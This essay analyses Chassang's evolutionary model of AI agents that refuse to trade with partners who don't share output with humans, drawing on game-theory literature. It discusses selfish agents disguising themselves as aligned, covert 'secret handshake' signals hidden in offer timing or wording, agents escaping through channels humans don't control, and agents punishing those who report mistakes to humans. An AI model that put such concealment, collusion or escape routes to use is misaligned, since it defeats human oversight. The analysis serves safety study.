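The hardest assumption to accept is that agents can detect violators. Chassang calls the visibility of constitutions the model's chief assumption. Anthropic, for example, publishes a good deal about the constitution of its Claude models, but outsiders can less easily check that an agent applies it at each important decision. A thorough check might also expose a company's internal information and trade secrets. Chassang's alternative is for agents to judge partners by their observed choices. A record of conduct is probably harder to fake than a document, but new agents don't have one, and an operator could relaunch an agent with a bad record under another name.

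Enforcers can improve on individual detection by working together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models how people might do this. Groups of 18 strangers play repeatedly, and each member can contribute to a common good or free-ride. Before play starts, punishers give up some payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, they contribute and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal.

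Punishers also lose less as more people join in. In the paper's main case, each of two punishers loses a quarter of what a lone punisher would, and each of four loses a sixteenth. Their combined loss from punishing one free-rider therefore halves with two punishers and halves again with four.

If a contribution produces twice its cost in benefits to the group, punishers who need at least three partners can persist in a stable mixture with non-punishers. But they spread only if they start above a certain share, which rises with the number of partners they demand. Punishers avoid this tipping point only in more favourable conditions. If contributions return four times their cost and group members are slightly related, at a level Boyd, Gintis and Bowles take from foraging societies, punishers who need one to three partners spread even when they are rare. A quorum of four punishers in a group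 of 18 is enough to obtain about two thirds of the benefits of a higher threshold.

AI agents could coordinate by sharing lists of violators. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of detection was too low for any tipping point. If enforcers pool three independent checks on each partner, the chance of detecting a violator rises to about 27%, and a tipping point appears at about 55%. This assumes that pooling uses no resources and that the checks are independent, but three copies of the same model might well miss the same violators. Shared lists also spread false accusations, so an aligned agent that one enforcer misjudges could lose its trade with all of them.

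Exclusion also works only if being refused leaves an agent worse off. In the farming game, agents meet partners at random, so a rare selfish agent almost always meets an enforcer and gets nothing. In a real market it could look for other selfish agents. Suppose, as an illustration, that each agent spends a fraction r of its rounds with partners of its own type and meets partners at random in the rest. A rare selfish agent then trades in r of its rounds and invests everything, while an enforcer invests 1 − s in every round, so the selfish type can invade when r is greater than 1 − s. If enforcers share half, r = 0.25 raises the tipping point from 66.7% to 77.8%, and at r = 0.5 there is no tipping point.

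Sorting has the opposite effect in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, where it helps punishers get started. The effects differ because human cooperators who deal only with each other keep the benefits of their cooperation, while AI enforcers who do the same still send part of their output to humans. Chassang makes a similar point about group competition. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), selection can favour costly punishment because groups that cooperate do better than groups that don't. Protecting humans doesn't give a group of AI agents this advantage unless humans do something in return.

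### Why concentrated production defeats exclusion

Chassang accepts that a population can discipline itself only while production remains largely decentralised. In the beer economy, a company that grows both crops and brews its own beer needs no partner, so nobody can exclude it. Its L in the general formula is zero, and no level of detection can make up for that. A violator that is only partly independent can also escape the pressure to share. With c = 0.05 and q = 0.5, it does so if refusals put less than 10% of its growth at risk.

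A large producer can also supply something that the enforcers can't easily get elsewhere, such as computing power or payment services. Refusing to deal with it could then hurt them as much as it hurts the producer. In the example with q = 0.5, raising k from 0.02 to 0.4 moves the tipping point from 31.8% to 75%. The formula also counts each producer as one agent, even though a single integrated producer could account for most of an economy's output, in which case even a 95% majority of small enforcers would have little effect.

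Chassang doesn't think that a few companies dominating the market for language models would necessarily cause this problem. Many separate agents could run on the same model and follow different constitutions, and the agents do the trading and refusing. That seems right for trade. But agents that share a model may share its blind spots, so a violator that learns to fool one enforcer may be able to fool most of them.

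### How selfish agents can pass as aligned

Refusing to deal with violators gives selfish agents a reason to look like enforcers. In the farming game, a perfect imitator would trade with everyone the enforcers trade with and keep all its beer. It would grow faster than the enforcers whatever their share, so there would be no tipping point. If the disguise reduces the imitator's growth by a fraction d, it still grows faster than the enforcers as long as d is smaller than s.

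Some disguises don't require an agent to cheat enforcers. Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) describes a mutant that can overturn an evolutionarily stable state if another stable state has higher payoffs. The mutant gives off a costless signal, which Robson called a secret handshake, and watches for the same signal in others. It behaves exactly like everyone else unless its partner also signals, in which case it switches to the behaviour that gives both of them higher payoffs.

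In the contract-format example, suppose everyone uses format A until a few newcomers appear that use A with ordinary agents and B when they recognise one another. The newcomers earn 2 in most deals and 3 in the rest, so they never do worse than the established agents and sometimes do better. The state "all A" is therefore stable against any mutant that uses a single format, but not against these newcomers.

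A norm of sharing with humans is exposed to this kind of mutant because agents end up with less under that norm than they would without it. Imagine agents that share half their beer whenever they trade with an enforcer but keep everything when they trade with one another. While they are rare, nearly all their trades are with enforcers, so they nearly always share. If they start at 1% of the population, they take a little over 100 generations to reach half of it, and then only about eight more to reach 99%. An enforcer that inspected its own trades for the first 50 generations would find nothing wrong. The growth figures are illustrative and assume that the enforcers never notice the signal.

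*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving together with preferences. Greater cognitive sophistication directly reduces an individual's fitness but gives it a chance to deceive less sophisticated partners about its preferences and intentions. When deception fails, the partners see each other's preferences.

Here, an outcome is efficient if it gives the players the highest total payoff. In games that offer a way to punish, an efficient outcome is stable only if a player gains less by breaking with it than the effective cost of deception. For each higher level of sophistication, divide the growth lost by the chance of deceiving a partner at the lowest level; the effective cost is the smallest of these ratios. As an illustration, if the extra sophistication reduces growth by 2% and works 40% of the time, the effective cost is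 5%, so a gain of 4% from breaking with the outcome wouldn't upset it, but a gain of 6% would.

Heller and Mohlin also find that, apart from special cases, only efficient outcomes can be stable. This is a problem for a norm that protects outsiders, because beer that goes to humans is lost to the agents, so sharing isn't efficient for them. A version of Robson's mutant can invade such a norm however much effort deception takes. Norm enforcers may still be able to resist, because they refuse partners for being of a different type, whereas preferences in Heller and Mohlin's main model depend only on what the players do. But Chassang's proof that norm enforcers drive out every rare mutant assumes that they can tell the types apart. They wouldn't detect an agent that had an identical constitution but hid its signal elsewhere, for example in the timing or wording of its offers.

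One defence is to make signalling costly. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider "liars", who signal that they will punish but never do. The cost of signalling has to be high enough that lying brings no advantage, and in their main case it is one and a half times the cost of contributing. Agents could require something similar, such as a deposit that a partner forfeits if it fails an audit. Honest enforcers would bear this cost too, which increases c.

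### When harsher penalties favour disguise

It might seem that harsher exclusion would always strengthen the norm. Lo and Zhao show that this can go wrong when the judges make mistakes. In this part of their model humans do the judging, and agents that they classify as selfish lose a fraction π of their copies. The judges misclassify an agent with probability ε. Four types compete:

- Selfish agents don't share. They avoid the penalty only when the judges make a mistake.
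- Compliant agents behave well at a cost of c. They suffer the penalty when the judges make a mistake.
- Display agents behave selfishly but pay c_D to look aligned, which always works.
- Escape agents pay c_E to copy themselves through channels that humans don't control.

Their Proposition 7 gives the range of penalties for which honest compliance grows fastest. The penalty must be above c/(1 − 2ε + cε), or open selfishness does better. It must also be below (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c)), or the lower-cost form of evasion does better. Evaders never suffer the penalty but honest agents sometimes do by mistake, so a harsher penalty gives evaders an advantage over honest agents.

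In their example, compliance costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and the judges are wrong 10% of the time. Honest compliance wins only for penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56. The growth of each type, relative to an agent with no costs or penalties, looks like this:

| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
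| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The range depends on the judges' accuracy. By the same formulas, an error rate of 5% removes the upper limit, so even a complete ban on agents classified as selfish would favour honesty. At 20% the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28, and at 30% no penalty favours honesty. The range depends just as much on the cost of disguise. If the cost of display is 11% instead of 15%, no penalty favours compliance at the original error rate, even though honesty still has a slightly lower cost.

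Refusal to trade is also a penalty, and in the farming game it becomes harsher as the enforcers' majority grows. When 95% of agents are enforcers, an openly selfish agent loses 95% of its trades. If the costs and error rate were those of Lo and Zhao's example, this penalty would be far above the limit of 0.56, and disguised selfish agents would outgrow honest ones. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a very large majority with imperfect detection may replace open selfishness with concealed selfishness. Enforcers could avoid this by checking again before they refuse, or by imposing a milder penalty such as a worse price.

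The result would also be hard to notice, because a survey of constitutions or test results would show an aligned majority that doesn't exist. Lo and Zhao add that when the penalties end, the selfish behaviour that was already common becomes visible. They compare this to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough not to, although here no agent has to plan anything.

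### Why enforcement can protect bad norms too

In the formula, the tipping point depends on how burdensome a norm is to follow, how reliably enforcers detect violations and how much violators lose, but not on what the norm is good for. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that following any rule can be the best option for everyone in a group if members punish both rule-breakers and members who fail to punish them.

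*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos and clothing customs among the practices that punishment can stabilise, along with harmful ones such as female genital cutting. On this account, norms tend to benefit a group only because groups compete with one another, which can happen without war or extinction because people may copy successful groups or move to them. According to *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, a model without competition between groups produces harmful norms as readily as beneficial ones, because whether a norm evolves depends on its cost to the individual, not its benefit to the group.

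AI agents could enforce a norm against human interests in the same way. Suppose agents refuse to deal with any agent that reports other agents' mistakes to humans. Agents lose nothing by staying silent, so c = 0. With the earlier values of k = 0.02, L = 0.4 and q = 0.5, the tipping point is about 9%, compared with 31.8% for the sharing norm, where c = 0.05. In this illustration, an early majority of aligned agents would need to keep the share of silent agents below 9%, which is much harder than keeping its own share above a third. Norms that protect humans are at a disadvantage because agents usually have to give something up to follow them.

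Even an aligned majority could lock in a mistake. For instance, developers might define benefit to humans poorly and correct the definition in later agents. Chassang describes two tests that norm enforcers can use to judge whether a partner is similar enough. They can refuse any partner whose principles differ from their own, or only partners whose principles fall short of their own in some respect. Enforcers using the first test would refuse the corrected agents along with the selfish ones. The second test would let corrected agents in, but enforcers would have to tell improvements from weakenings, and disguised agents would try to exploit that judgement.

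## How enforcement can fade when there are no violators

A lenient agent shares as much with humans as an enforcer does but trades with everybody. If an enforcer meets only agents that share with humans, it never refuses to trade, so a lenient agent does just as well. Chassang adds lenient agents to the farming game to check the two-type results. They could replace most of the enforcers without changing how much beer humans receive.

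Enforcers and lenient agents each send a fraction s of their beer to humans. Without selfish agents, every trade goes through and both types have a fitness of 1 − s, so selection favours neither. Chance still decides who wins each vacant plot, so the lenient share rises and falls at random, which is called neutral drift.

Now suppose a single selfish agent appears. Enforcers refuse it and lenient agents don't, so it trades with probability 1 − x. It invests everything, which makes its fitness 1 − x as well. It therefore grows faster than its neighbours once x falls below s. These illustrative figures, for s = 0.5, start at 100% enforcers and follow the drift downwards:

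| Enforcers | Lenient agents | Fitness of a lone selfish agent | Fitness of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The threshold here is 50%, compared with 66.7% when there are only enforcers and selfish agents. Enforcers do better in this mix because they can still trade with the lenient agents.

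If 1% of agents are selfish when enforcers have drifted down to 45%, the selfish share is only about 4% after ten generations, but it passes half in the nineteenth. A larger shock can cause a collapse while enforcers are still more common than that. If a faulty update turns a tenth of each type selfish in a population of 60% enforcers and 40% lenient agents, the selfish share dips just below 10% and then climbs, because lenient agents trade with the selfish ones and so become more common relative to enforcers. Ten generations after the update, most agents are selfish.

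### How quickly enforcers lose ground

Drift is much faster in small populations than in large ones. If every plot changes hands once per generation, chance typically moves an 80% share by about four percentage points in a population of 100, but by only 0.04 points in a population of a million. However, if millions of agents take their instructions from ten shared files, they may drift more like a population of ten.

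Mutation can erode enforcement without luck. If one enforcer in 1,000 loses its rule each generation and no agent regains it, half the enforcers will be gone after about 690 generations, whatever the population size. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle about humans than to rediscover it exactly. The same is probably true of a principle about whom to trade with.

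Mistakes make the problem worse by giving lenient agents an advantage. If enforcers wrongly refuse 1% of aligned partners, lenient agents grow about 1% faster than enforcers and go from 1% of the population to half in roughly 460 generations. At a 10% error rate, it takes about 44. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds a similar effect in a population of 100 players of a repeated game, where unconditional cooperators easily invade a population of retaliators because one accidental defection can start a long feud that lowers both retaliators' payoffs.

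### Why a longer chain of rules unravels

Making enforcers refuse lenient agents too doesn't solve the problem, because another agent could share and refuse violators while still dealing with lenient agents, and enforcers would then have to refuse that agent as well. Each fix adds another rule to a chain. Rule 0 is to share with humans, rule 1 is to deal only with agents that follow rule 0, rule 2 is to deal only with agents that follow rule 1, and so on. Chassang's Proposition 1 shows that no population relying on a finite chain of such rules, however long, can be evolutionarily stable while humans receive anything.

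The proof looks for the highest rule that anybody follows and considers a mutant that drops that rule but is otherwise identical to an existing type:

1. Only agents with the next rule up would check whether a partner follows the dropped rule, and there are none. Every agent therefore accepts the mutant whenever it would have accepted the original.
2. The mutant is no more selective than the original, so it completes at least as many trades.
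3. If the dropped rule is sharing itself, the mutant also keeps more beer.

The mutant's fitness is therefore never lower than the original's, and its numbers relative to the original never fall. The population can't return to exactly its former state, as evolutionary stability requires. Once the highest rule has disappeared, the same argument applies to the next one down. When only sharing is left, no punishment deters selfish agents.

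Proposition 1 does not cover the speed of the decline, and a longer chain does slow it. Under Chassang's fitness formula, a lenient agent does worse than its neighbours as long as any agents still follow rule 2 and refuse it. Rule 2 has to disappear almost completely before rule 1 can start to drift away, so each extra rule adds a stage to the decline.

A purely selfish population has no similar path back. A mutant that shares keeps less beer, and a mutant that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with. Both do strictly worse than the selfish agents around them, so neither can become more common through drift. This is why the all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable (Proposition 1, part 2).

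### The same problem in repeated games

Game theorists met this problem decades earlier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet for many rounds. In each round, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of strategies for this game, and the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod's work suggested that reciprocal strategies like tit-for-tat were evolutionarily stable, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomisation can be evolutionarily stable.

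Tit-for-tat is vulnerable because an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well when nobody defects. Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, distinguished harmless neutral mutants from those that give other mutants an advantage. In an indirect invasion, a type that couldn't invade by itself does so after a neutral mutant has spread.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran simulations in which mutual cooperation earns 3 per round, mutual defection earns 1, and a defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who earns nothing. Their games last four rounds on average. These numbers imply that a defector averages 1.75 per round against tit-for-tat and 4 against an unconditional cooperator. In a population made up of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, defectors therefore start to spread once tit-for-tat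 falls below about 44%.

Their strategies are small programs of any length, which mutation can extend, shorten or rewrite. Indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen had already proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that when another round is likely enough, every equilibrium is open to an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage. They conclude that more sophisticated strategies won't escape the cycle.

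In the repeated game, cooperation can also recover after defectors take over. Among unconditional defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner is a neutral mutant, so it can become more common by drift. Once it is common enough, a strategy that opens with two rounds of cooperation can spread. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations of defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators. The populations cycled through the three strategies, yet the time average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat. So enforcement that repeatedly fades can still be the normal state of a population, provided that it can recover. In the farming game, the all-selfish population has no neutral mutants among these types, so this result doesn't carry over.

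### A rule that refers to itself

Chassang's solution is to add a rule that covers itself. A norm enforcer compares its partner's whole list of rules, including the instruction to make this comparison, with its own. In a written constitution, it is enough to tell the agent to refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one". An agent that drops the rule then becomes a violator, so there is no highest rule that it can drop without penalty.

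A population made up entirely of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable and sends a positive amount to humans (Proposition 2). Norm enforcers refuse to trade with mutants, so a mutant with a population share of ε can trade only with its own kind and has a fitness of at most ε. A norm enforcer's fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε), so the mutant's share shrinks as long as ε is below (1 − s)/(2 − s). The tipping point is therefore no worse for enforcers than the one they face against selfish agents.

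This is a much better result than any finite chain can offer, but it needs several assumptions:

- Norm enforcers can see every partner's rules and read them correctly.
- They care enough about the norm to refuse a trade that would help them grow.
- They accept exact copies of themselves and refuse any partner that lacks one of their rules and has none that they lack.
- A norm enforcer follows every rule in the model, so every other type lacks at least one.

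Proposition 2 doesn't contradict the results on repeated games because it assumes that rules are visible. Tit-for-tat players see only their partners' moves, so they can't tell an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player until somebody defects. A norm enforcer who sees the rules can spot a lenient agent even when nobody violates the norm.

The drawback is that norm enforcers refuse agents that do humans no harm. If 95% of agents are norm enforcers and 5% are lenient, 9.5% of matches fail even though every agent is willing to share. At 80% and 20%, 32% fail. Humans also lose their share of the beer in each failed match. Finite enforcers that deal only with sharers would lose none of these trades. Language-model agents in Chassang's simulations also completed fewer trades under the self-referring rule.

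The strict form of the rule would shut out agents with a corrected definition of benefit to humans. It would also divide norm enforcers whose constitutions differ only in some detail. If two such groups make up 70% and 30% of the population, 42% of matches fail, and the smaller group dies out even though it protects humans just as well.

Misreading makes trades fail even when every agent follows the same rules. If each norm enforcer wrongly refuses to trade with another 5% of the time, just under 10% of their trades fail. A lenient agent never refuses anyone, so it does better than the enforcers unless they refuse it in at least about 10% of their meetings. Enforcers can easily do this if constitutions are public, but it could be hard if agents have to infer each other's rules from behaviour, since a lenient agent and an enforcer behave identically until a violator turns up.

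Records of conduct can support cooperation in other settings. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses strategies that depend on how often individuals have defected. When individuals live long and errors are rare, some of these strategies can withstand a small group of mutants that use a different cut-off number of defections, including mutants that always defect. The proof requires the loss from a partner's defection to be large enough relative to the gain from defecting. An enforcer in the farming game loses nothing by trading with a selfish agent, so the proof gives little reason to think enforcement would be stable there.

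### Whether drills or a few violators would keep the rule in use

If enforcement fades because agents never use it, occasional practice seems like a natural remedy, and the theory of repeated games offers some support for this. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake, because mistakes keep creating situations in which its rules matter. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) likewise finds that ongoing mutation promotes cooperation in the repeated game.

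The first of these results requires the strategy to be the best response to itself after every possible history, so retaliating has to be worthwhile for the agent that does it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it often is, because a player that stops cooperating with a defector stops losing to it. With García and van Veelen's payoffs, tit-for-tat averages 0.75 per round against a defector, while an unconditional cooperator averages 0.

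The farming game reverses this. A selfish partner's harvest makes as much beer as anyone else's, and the harm from its selfishness falls on humans, so an enforcer that refuses it loses a trade that a lenient agent would make. If mutation keeps 1% of the population selfish, lenient agents grow about 1% faster than enforcers and take roughly 460 generations to go from 1% to half of the sharing agents. If it keeps 5% selfish, they take about 90. A small, steady supply of real violators would therefore make enforcement fade faster, or at best make no difference if enforcers could immediately replace the partners they refuse.

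Drills could help preserve enforcement if failing them had consequences. Suppose that auditors send each agent a staged violator in 2% of rounds, in addition to its normal trade, and that an agent that accepts it loses half of that round's growth. Lenient agents then grow 1% more slowly than enforcers when there are no real violators. By the standard formula for a population that replaces one agent at a time, this reduces the chance that lenient agents, starting from a single one, take over a population of 100 only from 1% to about 0.6%. In a population of 1,000, the chance falls from 0.1% to less than one in a million. The drill becomes useless once real violators exceed about 1% of the population, because refusing them then slows enforcers' growth more than the drill slows that of lenient agents.

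Somebody also has to run the drills and impose the penalties. Humans could do this while they still have control, but Chassang's model assumes that they eventually lose it. If agents take over the job, running drills becomes one more burdensome rule that an agent can stop following, unless norm enforcers refuse to partner with agents that stop.

Drills would fit well with norm enforcement because they show whether an agent would refuse a violator, which ordinary trade in a peaceful population can't show. They would have to be hard to recognise, or an agent could refuse the staged violators and trade with the real ones. Using real violators for practice is dangerous because agents that repeatedly face weak safeguards can learn to get around them and pass on what they learned. Chassang compares this to antibiotic resistance, which can develop when bacteria meet doses too weak to stop them.

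## Whether a stable majority can last under repeated mutation

Norm enforcers can drive out any invader that is rare enough, as long as they can read their partners' rules. But that result covers only a single mutation, and a finite population that keeps mutating will eventually cross its tipping point by chance. How much of the time enforcers hold a majority in the long run therefore depends on how long the population takes to cross that point and how long it then stays past it.

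Peyton Young, one of the economists who introduced stochastic stability, raised this objection to the usual stability test in 1993, according to *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2010). Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, had already pointed out that evolutionary stability doesn't capture long-run stability under random effects, and defined a different test. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which successful strategies spread but mutations can occur in every period.

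### How rare mutations select a long-run state

A state passes the test if the fraction of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the mutation rate, ε, approaches zero and the population size stays fixed.

In the 1993 models, the state with the larger basin wins because it takes more mutations to leave, as the two contract formats showed. The farming game is more lopsided. With 100 farms and enforcers that share half their beer, it takes 34 selfish farms to tip a population of enforcers and 67 enforcers to tip a selfish one. If each farm independently has a 1% chance of changing type in a round, the first shift is about 10^66 times as likely as the second. Lowering the mutation rate ε makes both shifts rarer but increases the ratio between them, so as ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all of its time in the selfish state.

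### The odds in the farming game

Chassang uses a version of the test in which replacement is random too. One farm dies at a time, and a lone mutant can take over the whole population without further mutations if it is lucky enough in winning vacant plots. The probability of this is the mutant's fixation probability.

Suppose that k of the N farms are selfish. When the number of selfish farms next changes, the odds that it falls, against its rising, are

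(1 − s)(N − k)/k

With ten farms, s = 0.5 and one selfish farm, the odds are 4.5 to 1 against the selfish type. They shorten as it spreads, become even when it has a third of the population, and favour it after that. Multiplying these odds together along the path from one farm to all of them gives the fixation probabilities in Chassang's Proposition 3:

- One selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1).
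- One enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1).

With ten farms and s = 0.5, a lone selfish farm takes over about 2.6% of the time and a lone enforcer about 0.005%. A mutant that grew as fast as everyone else would take over 10% of the time. Both types have difficulty invading because nearly every other farm either refuses to trade with the mutant or is refused by it. The enforcer does much worse because sharing halves its growth at each of the nine steps from one farm to ten, which makes its chance 2^9 = 512 times smaller.

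If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population leaves each state at a rate proportional to the other type's fixation probability. The fraction of time that it spends as all enforcers is then

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

The table gives illustrative values from these formulas.

| Share of beer sent to humans | Farms | One selfish mutant takes over | One enforcer takes over | Long-run share of enforcers |
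|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.6% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 100 | 4 in 10^18 | 6 in 10^48 | 2 in 10^30 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 | 27% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 in 10^299 | 1 in 10^303 | 0.004% |

A less demanding norm does better, but only in a small enough population. At a sharing rate of 1%, enforcers prevail more than a quarter of the time with 100 farms and almost never with 1,000. Their small disadvantage compounds at every step of a takeover, and a larger population has more steps. Chassang concludes that norm enforcement is not stochastically stable. At any sharing rate above zero, the long-run share of enforcers approaches zero as the population grows.

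### How long an "unstable" majority lasts

According to the same table, however, a selfish mutant has about a 4 in 10^18 chance of taking over a population of 100 farms that share half their beer. A population that starts as all enforcers could therefore stay that way for longer than any period that matters in practice, however small the enforcers' long-run share.

If each new farm has a 1% chance of turning out to be the other type, the probabilities translate into waiting times, measured in generations of N replacements. On average, in a population of ten, enforcers last about 380 generations before a selfish mutant takes over, and the selfish state then lasts almost 200,000 generations. If a generation takes a day, sharing lasts about a year and the selfish state lasts more than five centuries.

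With 100 farms, the same method gives a wait of about 3 × 10^17 generations for the first selfish takeover. This is an overestimate, because the method assumes that each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. In Chassang's proof, the time that the population spends in mixed states is of order N²ε, where ε is the chance that a farm mutates between one replacement and the next. The method is reliable only if N²ε is small, which in practice means far less than one mutant per generation. A population of 100 farms with a 1% mutation rate gets about one per generation, so selfish mutants overlap and can trade with one another.

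Allowing for the overlap shortens the wait a great deal. These rough, illustrative figures are for 100 farms and s = 0.5, with mutation equally likely in both directions:

| Chance that a new farm is the other type | Average wait until selfish farms take over | If a generation takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 140 billion generations | about 400 million years |
| 5% | about 19,000 generations | about 50 years |
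| 10% | about 40 generations | about six weeks |

At a mutation rate of 1%, the majority is safe in practice, but at 10% it barely exists. A larger population would greatly lengthen the waits in all three rows, because chance fluctuations shrink relative to population size. Above a mutation rate of about 11.5%, a larger population no longer helps, because mutation creates selfish farms faster than enforcers can eliminate them and the population no longer has an enforcer majority to return to.

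The usual test of whether a majority will last, stochastic stability, can mislead because it lets the mutation rate go to zero while the population size stays fixed. The result can depend on whether mutation becomes rare or the population becomes large first. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* reports a model in which, with a low but fixed mutation rate and enough players, almost nobody plays the stochastically stable strategy in the long run. Large numbers of AI agents rewriting their own instructions every day are closer to this second case, so for them the expected time before the majority norm changes, at a realistic mutation rate, is a more useful measure.

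### What makes the change faster

The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that random errors may take an extremely long time to move a population between steady states, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes. Ellison's 1993 work also showed that change can be much faster when agents deal with only a few neighbours, because a small cluster of newcomers can do well locally while still a tiny minority overall.

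In an illustrative version of the farming game, the farms form a ring. Each farm trades with one of its two neighbours at random, and when a farm dies, one of those neighbours takes the plot, with odds that depend on how much each invested. Suppose enforcers share half. A single selfish farm has no willing partner and soon disappears. Two adjacent selfish farms trade half the time and invest everything, so each invests as much as an enforcer that trades every time and shares half. The enforcers bordering them lose half their trades and so invest half as much as the selfish farms. From this start, the selfish type spreads round the ring in nearly half of cases, and the odds are almost the same for a ring of 100 farms as for a ring of a million. An average over the whole population would therefore be a poor guide to the danger if agents mostly deal with the same few partners.

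Evolution is also faster when it can move in small steps between intermediate steady states, as Ellison (2000) showed in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*. A population of lenient agents is one such state. In a population of 100 enforcers that refuse only violators, a lenient mutant has a 1% chance of taking over by drift. A selfish mutant in the resulting population then reproduces twice as fast as its neighbours and takes over about half the time. Both events are far more likely than a direct selfish takeover, which had a probability of 4 in 10^18.

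Norm enforcers block this route by refusing lenient agents as well. By the same method, a lone lenient agent among 99 norm enforcers has only about a 2 in 10^30 chance of taking over. But another route opens if the enforcers accept any partner that shares up to two percentage points less than they do. A farm that sends humans 48% of its beer then trades with everyone, grows 4% faster than a farm that sends 50%, and has a roughly 4% chance of taking over. Once it has, a farm that sends 46% can replace the 48% farms in the same way. After 25 such steps humans get nothing, and the population never had to cross a tipping point. Enforcers avoid this if they tolerate no difference.

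### Which way agents mutate

These results also depend on whether agents mutate more often in some states than in others, which Bergin and Lipman (1996) studied in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. In their main example, everyone earns 8 if all agents use the first of two strategies and 6 if all use the second, but the first strategy spreads only when more than about 60% of agents use it. If the mutation rate is the same in every state, a large population ends up spending nearly all its time on the worse strategy, because it takes fewer mutations to leave the better one.

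Bergin and Lipman then let the mutation rate be ε while the worse strategy prevails and ε^a while the better one does. In a large population, the prediction reverses once a is above 3/2, because escaping the worse state takes more mutations but each one is more likely. If ε is 1%, for example, the rate in the better state would have to be below 0.1%.

Bergin and Lipman also prove a more general result. If mutation rates can vary freely between states, any long-run outcome that is possible without mutation is also the limit of the outcomes under some sequence of ever smaller mutation rates. In the farming game, this means that any division of time between a population of only enforcers and one of only selfish agents could result from some pattern of mutation. The conclusion that the population with the larger basin prevails comes from the assumption about mutation, and Bergin and Lipman argue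 that researchers need to explain why mutations happen before they can rely on that conclusion.

In the 1993 models, the same state wins as mutation rates fall towards zero even if one state's rate is always a tenth of the other's, because an escape takes many mutations and the number required matters more than any constant factor. In Chassang's model, a single mutation can begin a takeover in either direction, so a constant factor does matter. For enforcers to prevail half the time with ten farms and s = 0.5, selfish farms would have to turn into enforcers 512 times as often as enforcers turn selfish. With 100 farms, the factor is about 6 × 10^29. For a norm that costs 1% (s = 0.01), the factor is only 2.7 with 100 farms and about 23,000 with 1,000.

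Chassang calls equal mutation rates "likely optimistic", since principles are easier to lose than to restore. If enforcers lost their rule ten times as often as selfish farms acquired it, the enforcers' long-run share with ten farms would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. But Chassang thinks that concern for humans could reappear at some rate without anyone's help, because language models learn from text that discusses business ethics, charitable giving and reputation.

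The reasons agents experiment could also bias mutation. Bergin and Lipman find it natural that players experiment less when their payoffs are high. Every farm invests all its beer in a selfish population but only part of it in a population of enforcers. Agents that revise their rules in search of growth would therefore have more reason to revise them in the aligned state, which would be bad for humans.

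Experience might help an early majority, though. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which the mutation rate in a state falls quickly as the population visits that state more often. States that are common early on can then become very hard to leave. This is perhaps the most favourable theoretical case for a head start, but it requires agents to become less willing to alter a principle the longer they have followed it. An agent instructed to look for improvements after every round of work may never become less willing to change.

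### When many agents change at once

The long waits above depend on agents changing independently, but copies of one model can fail together.

Chassang's odds also imply the chance of a takeover from any starting number of selfish farms. For 100 farms and s = 0.5, with no further mutation, the illustrative results are:

| Farms that turn selfish together | Chance that selfish farms take over |
|---|---|
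| 1 | 4 in 10^18 |
| 10 | 1 in 65 million |
| 20 | 1 in 730 |
| 30 | 23% |
| 40 | 92% |

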